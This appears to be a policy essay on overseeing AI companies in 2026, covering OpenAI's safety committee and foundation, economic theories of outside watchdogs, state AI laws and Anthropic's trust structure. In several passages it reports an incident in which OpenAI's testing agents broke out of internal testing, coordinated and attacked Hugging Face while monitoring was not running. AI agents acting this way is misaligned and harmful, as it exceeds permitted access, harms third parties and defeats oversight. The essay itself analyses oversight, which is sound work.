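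Christiano comes close to the ideal. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard technique for training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move, because he joined seven weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident. That may be why OpenAI asked him, but it doesn't make him less independent, and he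 would be a poor choice for a company that wanted a quiet committee.

Christiano's continuing government job creates a new overlap. While overseeing OpenAI for the OpenAI Foundation, he remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models for the US government. The Foundation says he will recuse himself at the Center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. US criminal law already bars officials from taking part in matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. The promise goes further by covering evaluations of competitors' models, which can also affect OpenAI.

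The drawback is that the government loses one of its best-qualified people for the work he does best. And since he should not pass confidential information between the two posts, holding both may achieve little that he could not do in one.

METR, the evaluator that will study one of OpenAI's training runs, has a looser connection to Christiano, since it began as a team at his Alignment Research Center. Two of OpenAI's checks therefore partly share a way of thinking about AI risk. That way of thinking may be right, but if it overlooks a problem, both checks may miss it.

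Less is public about what directors may do after they leave. The California conditions include no cooling-off period, so a member of the safety committee could take a job at the company the day after leaving. People already move from the company to the Foundation. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now leads the Foundation's grants for making society more resilient to AI. He does not oversee the company, but he may have to decide whether to fund research that makes its products look dangerous. A one-year ban on committee members taking jobs at the company would be a small burden, since most of them have careers elsewhere.

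### Has the body ever said no?

A body that has never refused anything may have no real power, or the people it oversees may bring it only proposals they know it will accept. A few refusals with published reasons are a much better sign, particularly if some cost the company money.

The best evidence about OpenAI's committee is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain, quoting the transcript, reports that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had led to delays on many other occasions. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony was first-hand and under oath, and two formal requests in about 20 months suggest that the committee is more than a formality. But he was describing his own committee, in a case that OpenAI was defending. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, why,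 or for how long. The company may not have pushed back because it accepts the committee's authority, or because the delays were too short to be worth fighting over.

Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer in the 80,000 Hours interview, doubted that four volunteer directors would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions of dollars. He also co-wrote both Not For Private Gain reports, so the doubts in those reports are not independent of his. Kolter's testimony doesn't resolve these doubts, because it left open how much the delays had cost.

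The Hugging Face incident was a harder test for the committee than a launch, and it is still unclear how the committee did. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on their own systems on 19 July and connected it to that attack only the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on OpenAI's technical report to describe the missed warnings.

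Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before July, or had any say in restarting the tests. It may not have had the power to stop them, because the agents broke out during internal testing and the halt power in the California conditions covers releases. The committee does oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its right to approve company actions related to safety could extend to a decision to restart risky tests. But the 2024 document that sets out its authority isn't public. If the approval right covers only releases, the committee's strongest power comes too late to prevent accidents during internal testing like this one.

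After the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the committee would oversee the company's review of it, and a spokesperson repeated this in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The committee was a reasonable choice because it has the authority to demand answers. But the failure happened under its own oversight, so the review is unlikely to reveal much about the committee.

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI announced the pauses as its own decisions, and whether the committee had asked for them is not public. At the start of September, the company released Astra, a model it had provisionally judged might have critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів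 відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), based on TechCrunch's coverage, says the committee has the final word on releases such as Astra's, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. So the committee presumably allowed the release. That may have been sound if the new safeguards were good enough, but the committee has not published its reasons.

The company's first annual report on its mission could answer some of this by listing what the committee delayed and why. The company had not published it by September 2026, and there was still no press coverage of one in early December, more than a year after the restructuring. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. Bonta alleged that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" and resulted from a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and his office said the company had not answered its detailed questions, according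 to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has yet to answer the allegations in court. Kolter's account of the two delays came out only because of an earlier lawsuit, and this one may reveal what the committee knew in the summer of 2026.

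## Opposition from outside bodies

Kolter's testimony came out in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor. Musk had his own reasons to sue, but the trial still produced sworn evidence that OpenAI had not volunteered. This is *outside opposition*, or resistance from bodies the institution does not control.

The institution does not choose or pay the people in outside bodies, so they can object without risking their posts. But they know far less than insiders do, and many cannot stop the institution from acting. A judge can order a company to hand over documents or halt a project, while a newspaper can only publish. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *A republican dispersion of powers* (2020), likens a government's outside critics to editors, who do not write the text but can demand changes and sometimes reject it. Unlike editors, who see the whole draft,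 outsiders usually see only what someone shows them.

### Inspections and complaints

An overseer without inside knowledge can look for problems or wait for someone to complain. The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz called the first method "police patrols" and the second "fire alarms" in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's decisions by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this method as centralised, active, direct and costly. With fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and a way to challenge decisions, and responds when they raise a challenge.

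Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did little patrolling, or looking for problems itself. McCubbins and Schwartz answered that its members had sensibly chosen to rely on alarms, such as complaints from constituents. Patrols take up a lot of a member's time and earn little credit with voters, whereas constituents thank a member who fixes their complaints.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 100 of them are unlawful. Staff who review 200 at random will find two of these on average. If three in ten of the people harmed complain to Congress, it will learn of about 30. But people complain only if they know they have been harmed and whom to blame. If the unlawful decisions secretly relax safety checks at chemical plants, there may be no complaints until a plant explodes, and a random review is then much more useful, even if it finds only two cases.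 Complaints also favour groups that are organised enough to make them. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave, so it matters which problems reach a hearing.

The Hugging Face incident shows both the value and the limits of relying on outsiders to complain. Hugging Face reported the break-in four days before OpenAI's staff traced it to their own agents. As the victim, it had records of the break-in and a reason to speak up. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, no outsider would have had anything to complain about. Detecting dangerous behaviour inside an AI company therefore needs something closer to a patrol, which looks for problems without waiting for a complaint.

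### What gives a watchdog a reason to look

Investigating costs money, so people seldom do it unless they stand to gain. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) models this with a regulator, a monopoly and its customers. The regulator knows whether the firm's costs are high or low. It can report high costs when they are low, in return for a bribe or the prospect of a job from the firm. The customers can pay to investigate, and if they find proof, a court corrects the price and the regulator loses its income.

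Suppose an investigation costs a consumer group 10 and exposing a false report saves its members 100. The group gains from investigating only if more than one in ten of the high-cost reports are false. If the regulator lied more often than that, the group would check every report and the regulator would no longer gain from lying. If it lied less often, the group would never check and the regulator could lie without being caught. So about one in ten high-cost reports end up being false.

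How often the group checks depends on what the regulator has to lose. If a lie earns the regulator 30 and exposure means losing a salary of 60, checking one report in three is just enough to deter lying. With a salary of 120, one in five is enough. Paying regulators well and having outsiders watch them are therefore partial substitutes. If the state pays half of the group's expenses, false reports fall to one in twenty. The group checks no more often than before, so the number of investigations would not show the subsidy's benefit.

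In the model, a watchdog also needs a stake in the particular decision. If the government covers a firm's fixed costs from taxes, a false report doesn't change the price, so customers have no reason to investigate and the regulator always lies. Taxpayers lose money, but each loses too little to act. If the firm has to cover its fixed costs from what customers pay, prices are less efficient, but each false report raises bills, so customers have a reason to investigate. Laffont and Tirole suggested that this might help explain why some American regulators are not allowed to subsidise the utilities they oversee.

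The public's interest in safe AI, like taxpayers' interest, is huge in total, but no person or group recovers enough from an investigation to pay for it. There will probably be too few watchdogs unless donors or governments fund them, and it is hard to fund them well. Laffont and Tirole pointed out that nobody can set a fair reward in advance when one finding may be about the brand of pencils an agency buys and another about inflated prices across an industry. A watchdog may also take a bribe to keep quiet. Customers have an advantage because their savings grow with the size of the wrong they expose, but Laffont and Tirole left open whether leaders of consumer groups are harder to bribe than other watchdogs.

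### Why opposed advocates may find more than a neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that a neutral investigator may look less hard for evidence than an outsider with a stake in the decision, even though the outsider is biased. The argument applies when pay or reputation depends on the decision rather than directly on the evidence, as with a lawyer who earns a fee only by winning.

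Suppose a government can build a nuclear plant, build a coal plant or do neither. Searching for evidence in favour of each plant costs 10 and succeeds 60% of the time. The government builds a plant if the evidence favours only that one, and does nothing if it has evidence for both or for neither. A single investigator gets a bonus if a plant goes ahead. If she investigates only one plant, she has a 60% chance of the bonus. If she investigates both, she gets it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The second search therefore takes effort and makes the bonus less likely, and a larger bonus gives her even more reason to skip it.

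Now suppose the government hires one advocate for each plant and pays each only if that plant goes ahead. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), and one who doesn't search never wins. A fee of 42 is enough to cover the cost of searching, so the government gets both searches. If it could pay directly for each piece of good evidence, one investigator would do, but good evidence is often impossible to define before anyone has found it.

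The drawback is that advocates hide whatever hurts their side. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, found the same trade-off in a model of a single adviser. An adviser who disagrees with the decision maker works harder to gather information but reveals less of it. Some legal systems limit this by requiring disclosure. In the United States, for example, prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that helps the accused.

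Even someone who wants a proposal approved may do better with a sceptical reviewer. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) models a process in which scrutiny pushes the proposer to improve the proposal, and an expert who already favours it can reduce its chance of approval. This happens when the proposer is easy to motivate and the alternative to the proposal isn't too attractive. An AI company that wants the public to accept its safety claims might therefore gain from inviting a critic to examine them.

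### A seat between the regulator and the firm

Advocates can do little if the regulator and the firm settle everything in private. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Tripartism* (1991), proposed bringing in a third party. A regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, with the firm fixing problems promptly and the regulator forgiving small lapses. But the same conditions also make it easier for the firm to capture the regulator, and the usual precautions, such as rotating staff and limiting discretion, also make cooperation harder.

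Under Ayres and Braithwaite's plan, a public interest group would get the regulator's information, a seat at its negotiations with the firm and the same right to sue the firm. The firm would gain little from winning over the regulator, because the group could still sue. Other groups could compete for the seat, so the firm could not rely on winning over the group that held it. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that some kinds of capture are good for the public. For instance, a regulator might ignore a paperwork offence while the firm replaces a dangerous machine.

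Swedish workplace safety law comes close to providing opposition from an outside body. A safety representative, usually appointed by a union, can stop work that poses an immediate and serious danger until a state inspector has ruled on it. The representative has information and a veto, which outsiders usually lack, but is also an employee of the firm and so depends on laws against retaliation.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. These groups have members and donors whose wishes may differ from the public's. Competition for the seat helps only if someone trustworthy awards it, and a captured regulator would choose a timid group. Letting the people at risk elect the group would be safer, but that is easier in a factory than among everyone an AI model might affect.

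Braithwaite (1997) later extended the separation of powers to business itself. In the essay, reprinted in a later collection as *On speaking softly and carrying big sticks* (2017), he argued for many centres of power, private as well as public, including directors, auditors, unions and consumer groups. Each would be able to check the others, but none would be fully independent of them. He thought persuading or shaming people into accepting responsibility controls abuse better than threatening punishment. A manager whose bonus depends on a bad practice may ignore a fine, but a director or an accountant who gains nothing from the practice may act once someone points it out. In one of his examples, Australia's consumer regulator offered the carpet retailer Solomons a settlement that included voluntary compensation for customers, worth more than the fine a court was likely to impose.

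This is a more hopeful theory than the economic models, because it needs only one decent person with some power. If each of 20 people independently has a 10% chance of being such a person, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. But people who work for the same company share a culture and a payroll, so the real figure is lower, which is a reason to put some of the 20 outside the company.

### Brazil's audit lottery

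The best measurements of outside scrutiny come from Brazil, where towns spend large sums of federal money on schools, clinics and public works. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by lottery and sending auditors to check how each had spent the money. The auditors publish their reports and pass evidence of crimes to prosecutors. They work for the federal government, so a mayor cannot hire, pay or dismiss them.

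*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares towns that had already been audited with towns being audited for the first time. This was possible because the lottery sometimes picked the same town twice. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 towns, which implies about 290 repeat audits. Because chance decided which towns were in each group, other differences between the groups should roughly cancel out.

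In one study, a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action against the town 20% more likely. A town that would have had 50 corrupt irregularities would have about 46. The effect is real but modest for a full inspection by outsiders with legal access to the books. The figures exclude corruption that the auditors could not detect, so if officials learned to hide it better, the true effect would be smaller.

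J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* points out that courts and voters can punish corruption only if someone detects it. An earlier study by Ferraz and Finan found that mayors whose audits revealed corruption before the 2004 election did worse at the polls, especially in places with a local radio station to spread the news. But Avis and colleagues estimated that most of the fall in corruption came from officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. Publicity alone would probably have achieved less, and AI evaluators such as METR have no prosecutor to act on their findings.

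### How outside opposition goes wrong

The Brazilian auditors needed nothing from the towns, but many outside bodies need something from the institution they watch, usually money or information. A reporter who relies on a company's staff for stories may avoid one that would make them stop talking, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may hold back in the same way. Funding from a shared pool removes the dependence for money, and a legal right of access removes the dependence for information. Where neither exists, it helps to have several outsiders who depend on different people, because the institution then has to win over all of them.

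An opponent can also use its power to obstruct things that most people want. In 2021 a residents' group persuaded a court to freeze enrolment at the University of California, Berkeley, because the university had not properly studied the environmental effects of adding students. The university expected to admit about 3,000 fewer students in 2022 as a result. The state legislature changed the law that March, within two weeks of the university's final defeat in court. The residents had a real complaint about housing and noise, but the law let them block the growth in enrolment without weighing its benefits.

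One remedy is to let outsiders force a review, with a deadline, but leave the final decision to someone who answers to the wider public. Another is to require solid evidence before a court overrules anybody. Laffont and Tirole noted that a lower standard of proof encourages people to investigate but also leads courts to reverse more correct decisions.

Fear of investigation can do harm even if the investigators behave well. In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* (2001), Prendergast argued that outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated, citing the Los Angeles police. Suspects may complain about being arrested, but hardly anyone complains when an officer decides not to make an arrest. Investigators who rely on complaints will therefore push officers to do too little. Checking a random sample of cases, including those in which nobody acted, would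 correct part of this bias.

Conflict can also escalate until neither side tells the other anything. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups, and the nonprofits called this intimidation. Whatever the motive, a legal demand for documents is a far heavier burden for a group with a handful of staff than for OpenAI. To limit escalation, Braithwaite recommends starting with persuasion, moving to penalties in steps, and stepping back down once the other side cooperates. That works only if the outsider can credibly threaten a penalty, and most critics of AI companies cannot.

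### What the state AI laws give outsiders

Three American states have passed laws that entitle outsiders to information about AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish their frameworks and must report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

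In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the Illinois audits are patrols and the whistleblower protection is a fire alarm. The incident reports are an odd mixture of the two, because the developer has to report itself. The reporting deadline is also of little use until the developer understands what has happened. Counting from the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, a 72-hour limit would have expired a week after the victim publicly disclosed the attack. The break-in may not even have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

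When a company publishes a framework, outsiders can hold the company to it, and a state can treat a broken promise as an offence. But California's incident reports go to state officials and are exempt from public records requests, so journalists and researchers will see only anonymised summaries. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A company is more likely to fear being sued by the attorney general and having to hand over documents than to fear the fine.

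The Illinois audits could matter most, since they don't require anyone to notice a problem first. Their value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did in Gujarat. If Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, as companies normally do, it should at least have someone else recheck a random sample of the auditors' work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who can lose their jobs for sharing it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns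 or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside evaluator, and talking to METR was part of the job.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company does need rules about confidential information, and a researcher who ignores them can do real damage, such as by revealing a security weakness. But here the company wrote the rules, investigated the breach and decided the penalty, and the information was going to a body that was supposed to check the company. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees can't see the evidence either, so the cautious choice for them is to tell evaluators less, which would weaken the evaluators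 even if every dismissal was justified.

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act on it. Private evaluators are not on that list, so a researcher has clearer protection for going to the attorney general, a drastic step, than for answering a question from METR. A legislature could close this gap by adding approved evaluators. In the meantime, a company and its evaluator could agree in writing on which subjects employees may discuss freely, and have someone neither side controls decide disputed cases.

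Press coverage has sometimes worked better than any formal channel. In May 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Within about a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce those terms. Publicity worked quickly because the practice was easy to explain and easy to end. A dispute about whether a model is safe to train is harder to explain, and a company would find it harder to give up the training.

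### Rivals who want to restrain one another

Competitors are in some ways the best-informed outsiders, because they understand the technology and can test each other's products. They also gain if a rival's faults come to light. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models for dangerous behaviour and published what they found. The tests needed both companies' consent and did not cover unreleased models.

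Rivals can run into legal trouble if they go from exposing one another to agreeing on limits. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it has no general exception for good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, holding that the society's claim that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings was no defence. An agreement among AI companies to delay their most powerful models might face the same objection.

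Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders in effect agreed to an AI slowdown by publicly supporting one. The subscribers will need to prove an actual agreement, because companies may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately and say so. But winners of such cases receive three times their losses, which makes the suit worth bringing and gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even harmless conversations about safety.

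Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Caution is justified because companies that meet to discuss slowing down could also agree on prices, or agree to stop publicising each other's failures, which would deprive the public of one of its few well-informed checks on them. The Justice Department already lets companies describe a planned arrangement and ask whether it would sue. Companies could use that procedure for a plan to share test results and incident reports, with a government official present at the meetings. A limit on training or release would be safer as a law that binds every developer, since the companies would not have to agree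 on it among themselves.

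## How AI developers and proposed AI projects divide oversight

Until a law binds every AI developer, much depends on how each company divides power internally. A foundation controls OpenAI but shares nine directors with it. Anthropic, which began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, splits control between its seven co-founders and a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company.

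### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two special shares that carry most of the control but pay their owners nothing. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many shares Anthropic issues later. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it choose directors. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but never more than 49.9% of the vote in total.

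The founders have far more votes than their stake would normally give them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. If they keep their promise to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, needs three of the others to agree with him. If no majority of founders agrees, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the public's, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

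The board has seven seats. An Associated Press story on the site of Boston 25 News explains who fills them.

| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | All shareholders, so in practice the founders |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to any appointment or removal |

Anthropic's founders are likely to control its nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on it. The audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors. But Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from having a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic plans to use the exemption.

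Suppose the trust wants to hold back a risky model and the company's managers refuse. The trust can replace its own three directors with people who agree with it, but they would hold only three of the seven votes. It also needs the seventh director's vote, and it cannot remove that director without the committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust can appoint and remove four directors, which is one too many.

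An empty seat weakens the trust further. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had chosen, left the board in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so for more than four months Amodei would have won any evenly split vote in which he had no conflict of interest. The founders did not cause this, since it was the trust's job to fill the seat.

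The trust also has no direct say over what the company does. It does not run operations or set strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it cannot dismiss the chief executive. The board has a safety and risk committee, but the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee, whatever its weaknesses, has a written power to halt a release. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trust before taking a few drastic steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave the trustees time to object through their directors.

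### Who moves between the trust and the company

Anthropic has avoided OpenAI's main overlap, because none of the four trustees in October was also a director. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. These four can judge a bad board decision without having voted for it. But because they are not on the board, they depend on the company and its directors for most of what they know about the company.

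The fifth trustee, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, gave up his place in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). When Anthropic announced his appointment as a trustee, Shah praised his background in law and international affairs, which also suited him for the later job. Nobody has shown that he did the company any favours as a trustee. But the remaining trustees now know that they could be offered such a job, and one of their main tasks is to choose directors who will stand up to the people who might offer it. A one-year cooling-off period would be an easy remedy.

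The founders helped choose the first trustees, but trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. A trustee who displeases the managers therefore need not lose the post, but the trustees can also keep choosing the same sort of person. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, observed in 2026 that the trust seemed strong on foreign policy and economic disruption but weak on the danger of losing control of AI. Stubbs, who joined later, is a physicist. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, had expertise in loss of control, but he left in 2024 and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

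### Why Anthropic chose this, and how the trust could end

Anthropic explained in 2023 that trustees with no financial interest in the company could balance the public's interests against those of its stockholders. The founders' share is supposed to protect the company from shareholder revolts, because the founders can outvote other shareholders. An ordinary listed company could face such a revolt if it delayed a profitable model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic's draft prospectus called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned investors that decisions might conflict with the company's financial interests.

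Nobody can easily outvote the founders if they misjudge what the mission requires. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" may sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and not ask the right questions about it. The trustees are there to ask those questions, and their backgrounds make them less likely to share the founders' assumptions. But the trustees need to win over at least one director whom they cannot remove.

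The trust is also less secure than its permanent share suggests. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's outside lawyers wrote, describes the same provision. Anthropic called the provision a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, replied that a trust stockholders can overrule might be unable to do anything they dislike, and that outsiders could not tell because the company had not published the details. Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but pointed to the same provision.

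The listing changed who might use that power. Employees will receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and these shares vote only on a few special matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is better than letting outside investors overrule it, since employees who have given away stock have less reason to put profit first. But the employees also work for the founders and probably admire many of them.

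The founders' share eventually disappears. If fewer than three of the seven remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment. Class A holders would then elect the three ordinary directors, and the trust would keep its powers. KSL reports that the board would also become staggered, with only some directors facing election each year, which makes a quick takeover harder. So the trust will be strongest after most of the founders have left. Mowshowitz expects that to be well after the period in which Anthropic expects AI to change the world. If he is right, the founders will make the most dangerous decisions.

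### When staff and investors side with the person removed

A board with undisputed legal power can still lose a dispute with its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no votes on it. Four of its six members made the decision, and the other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day.

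The law gave Altman no way to overturn the decision, but the people the board relied on could go elsewhere. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group and said their colleagues would be welcome. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and now sits on the safety committee.

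The board could have held out only if it was willing to lose most of the company's staff. It had made holding out harder by giving the staff almost no explanation and having no permanent successor ready. Its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, soon joined those calling for Altman's return. If the board had given the staff evidence they believed, it might have kept enough of them to hold out. A law firm that later reviewed the events found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not a concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the staff's resistance was not simply a victory of money over safety. Employees can also be a useful check when they refuse to follow a board that acts on weak grounds, but they can't tell whether the grounds are weak if they haven't heard the board's reasons.

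Anthropic's trust would face a similar problem if it tried to force out Dario Amodei. Its directors would need a fourth vote, and even if they got one, the six other founders could still elect three directors and might persuade employees to help them overrule the trust. Anthropic's strategic partners Amazon and Google also have leverage, though they hold mainly non-voting shares. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to spend about $110 billion on computing from Amazon and $111 billion from Google. It depends on them so heavily that it cannot ignore their view of who should run the company. The trust could best prepare by getting its own information, putting its concerns in writing and getting to know senior staff before any dispute arises.

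### Internal auditors, approval bodies and protected staff

A board's power to dismiss executives is of little use for everyday problems such as a skipped test or an ignored warning. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, argued for an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team would be the third line of defence in the three-line model that banks use. It would check whether the people who test models follow the company's procedures and whether anybody acts on the results, but would not test models itself. In the spring of 2026, for example, an auditor could have asked what OpenAI had done about the unauthorised traffic its engineers had noticed in May. Schuett also suggested that employees could take concerns to the team.

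He noted that audit adds friction, that management can capture the auditors, and that the team is only as good as its members' ability to spot bad practice. The last limit is a particular problem for AI, because the people best able to judge a new model's safety tests usually work on those tests. A small team could still check simpler things that matter a great deal, such as whether the monitoring software was running, which it was not in OpenAI's internal tests.

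A second proposal covers models that a company uses internally before release or never releases. A developer's most capable model may spend months writing code and running experiments where customers and outside researchers cannot see what it does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, recommended that companies give one team daily control of internal use and set up a separate oversight board to approve and review that use. Unlike a committee that approves releases, such a board would have covered the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But a developer may produce new versions of a model every few days, and a board that had to approve each one would either halt research or approve versions without reading the applications. It would do better to approve kinds of use, such as letting a model run unsupervised or connect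 to the internet, and to review individual models only when they are clearly more capable than the last one approved.

Some proposals restrict who may oversee safety. Anthropic has a *responsible scaling officer*, who is responsible for seeing that the company follows its own safety policy. In October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He understood the models but also had a large interest in building them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, a signatory must make a senior executive responsible for monitoring how it manages severe risks, and that executive may not also be responsible for research or product development. A company whose chief scientist does the monitoring can comply by giving that job to someone else and keeping the scientist as an adviser. The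 code also calls for a separate party, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the company's risk management works.

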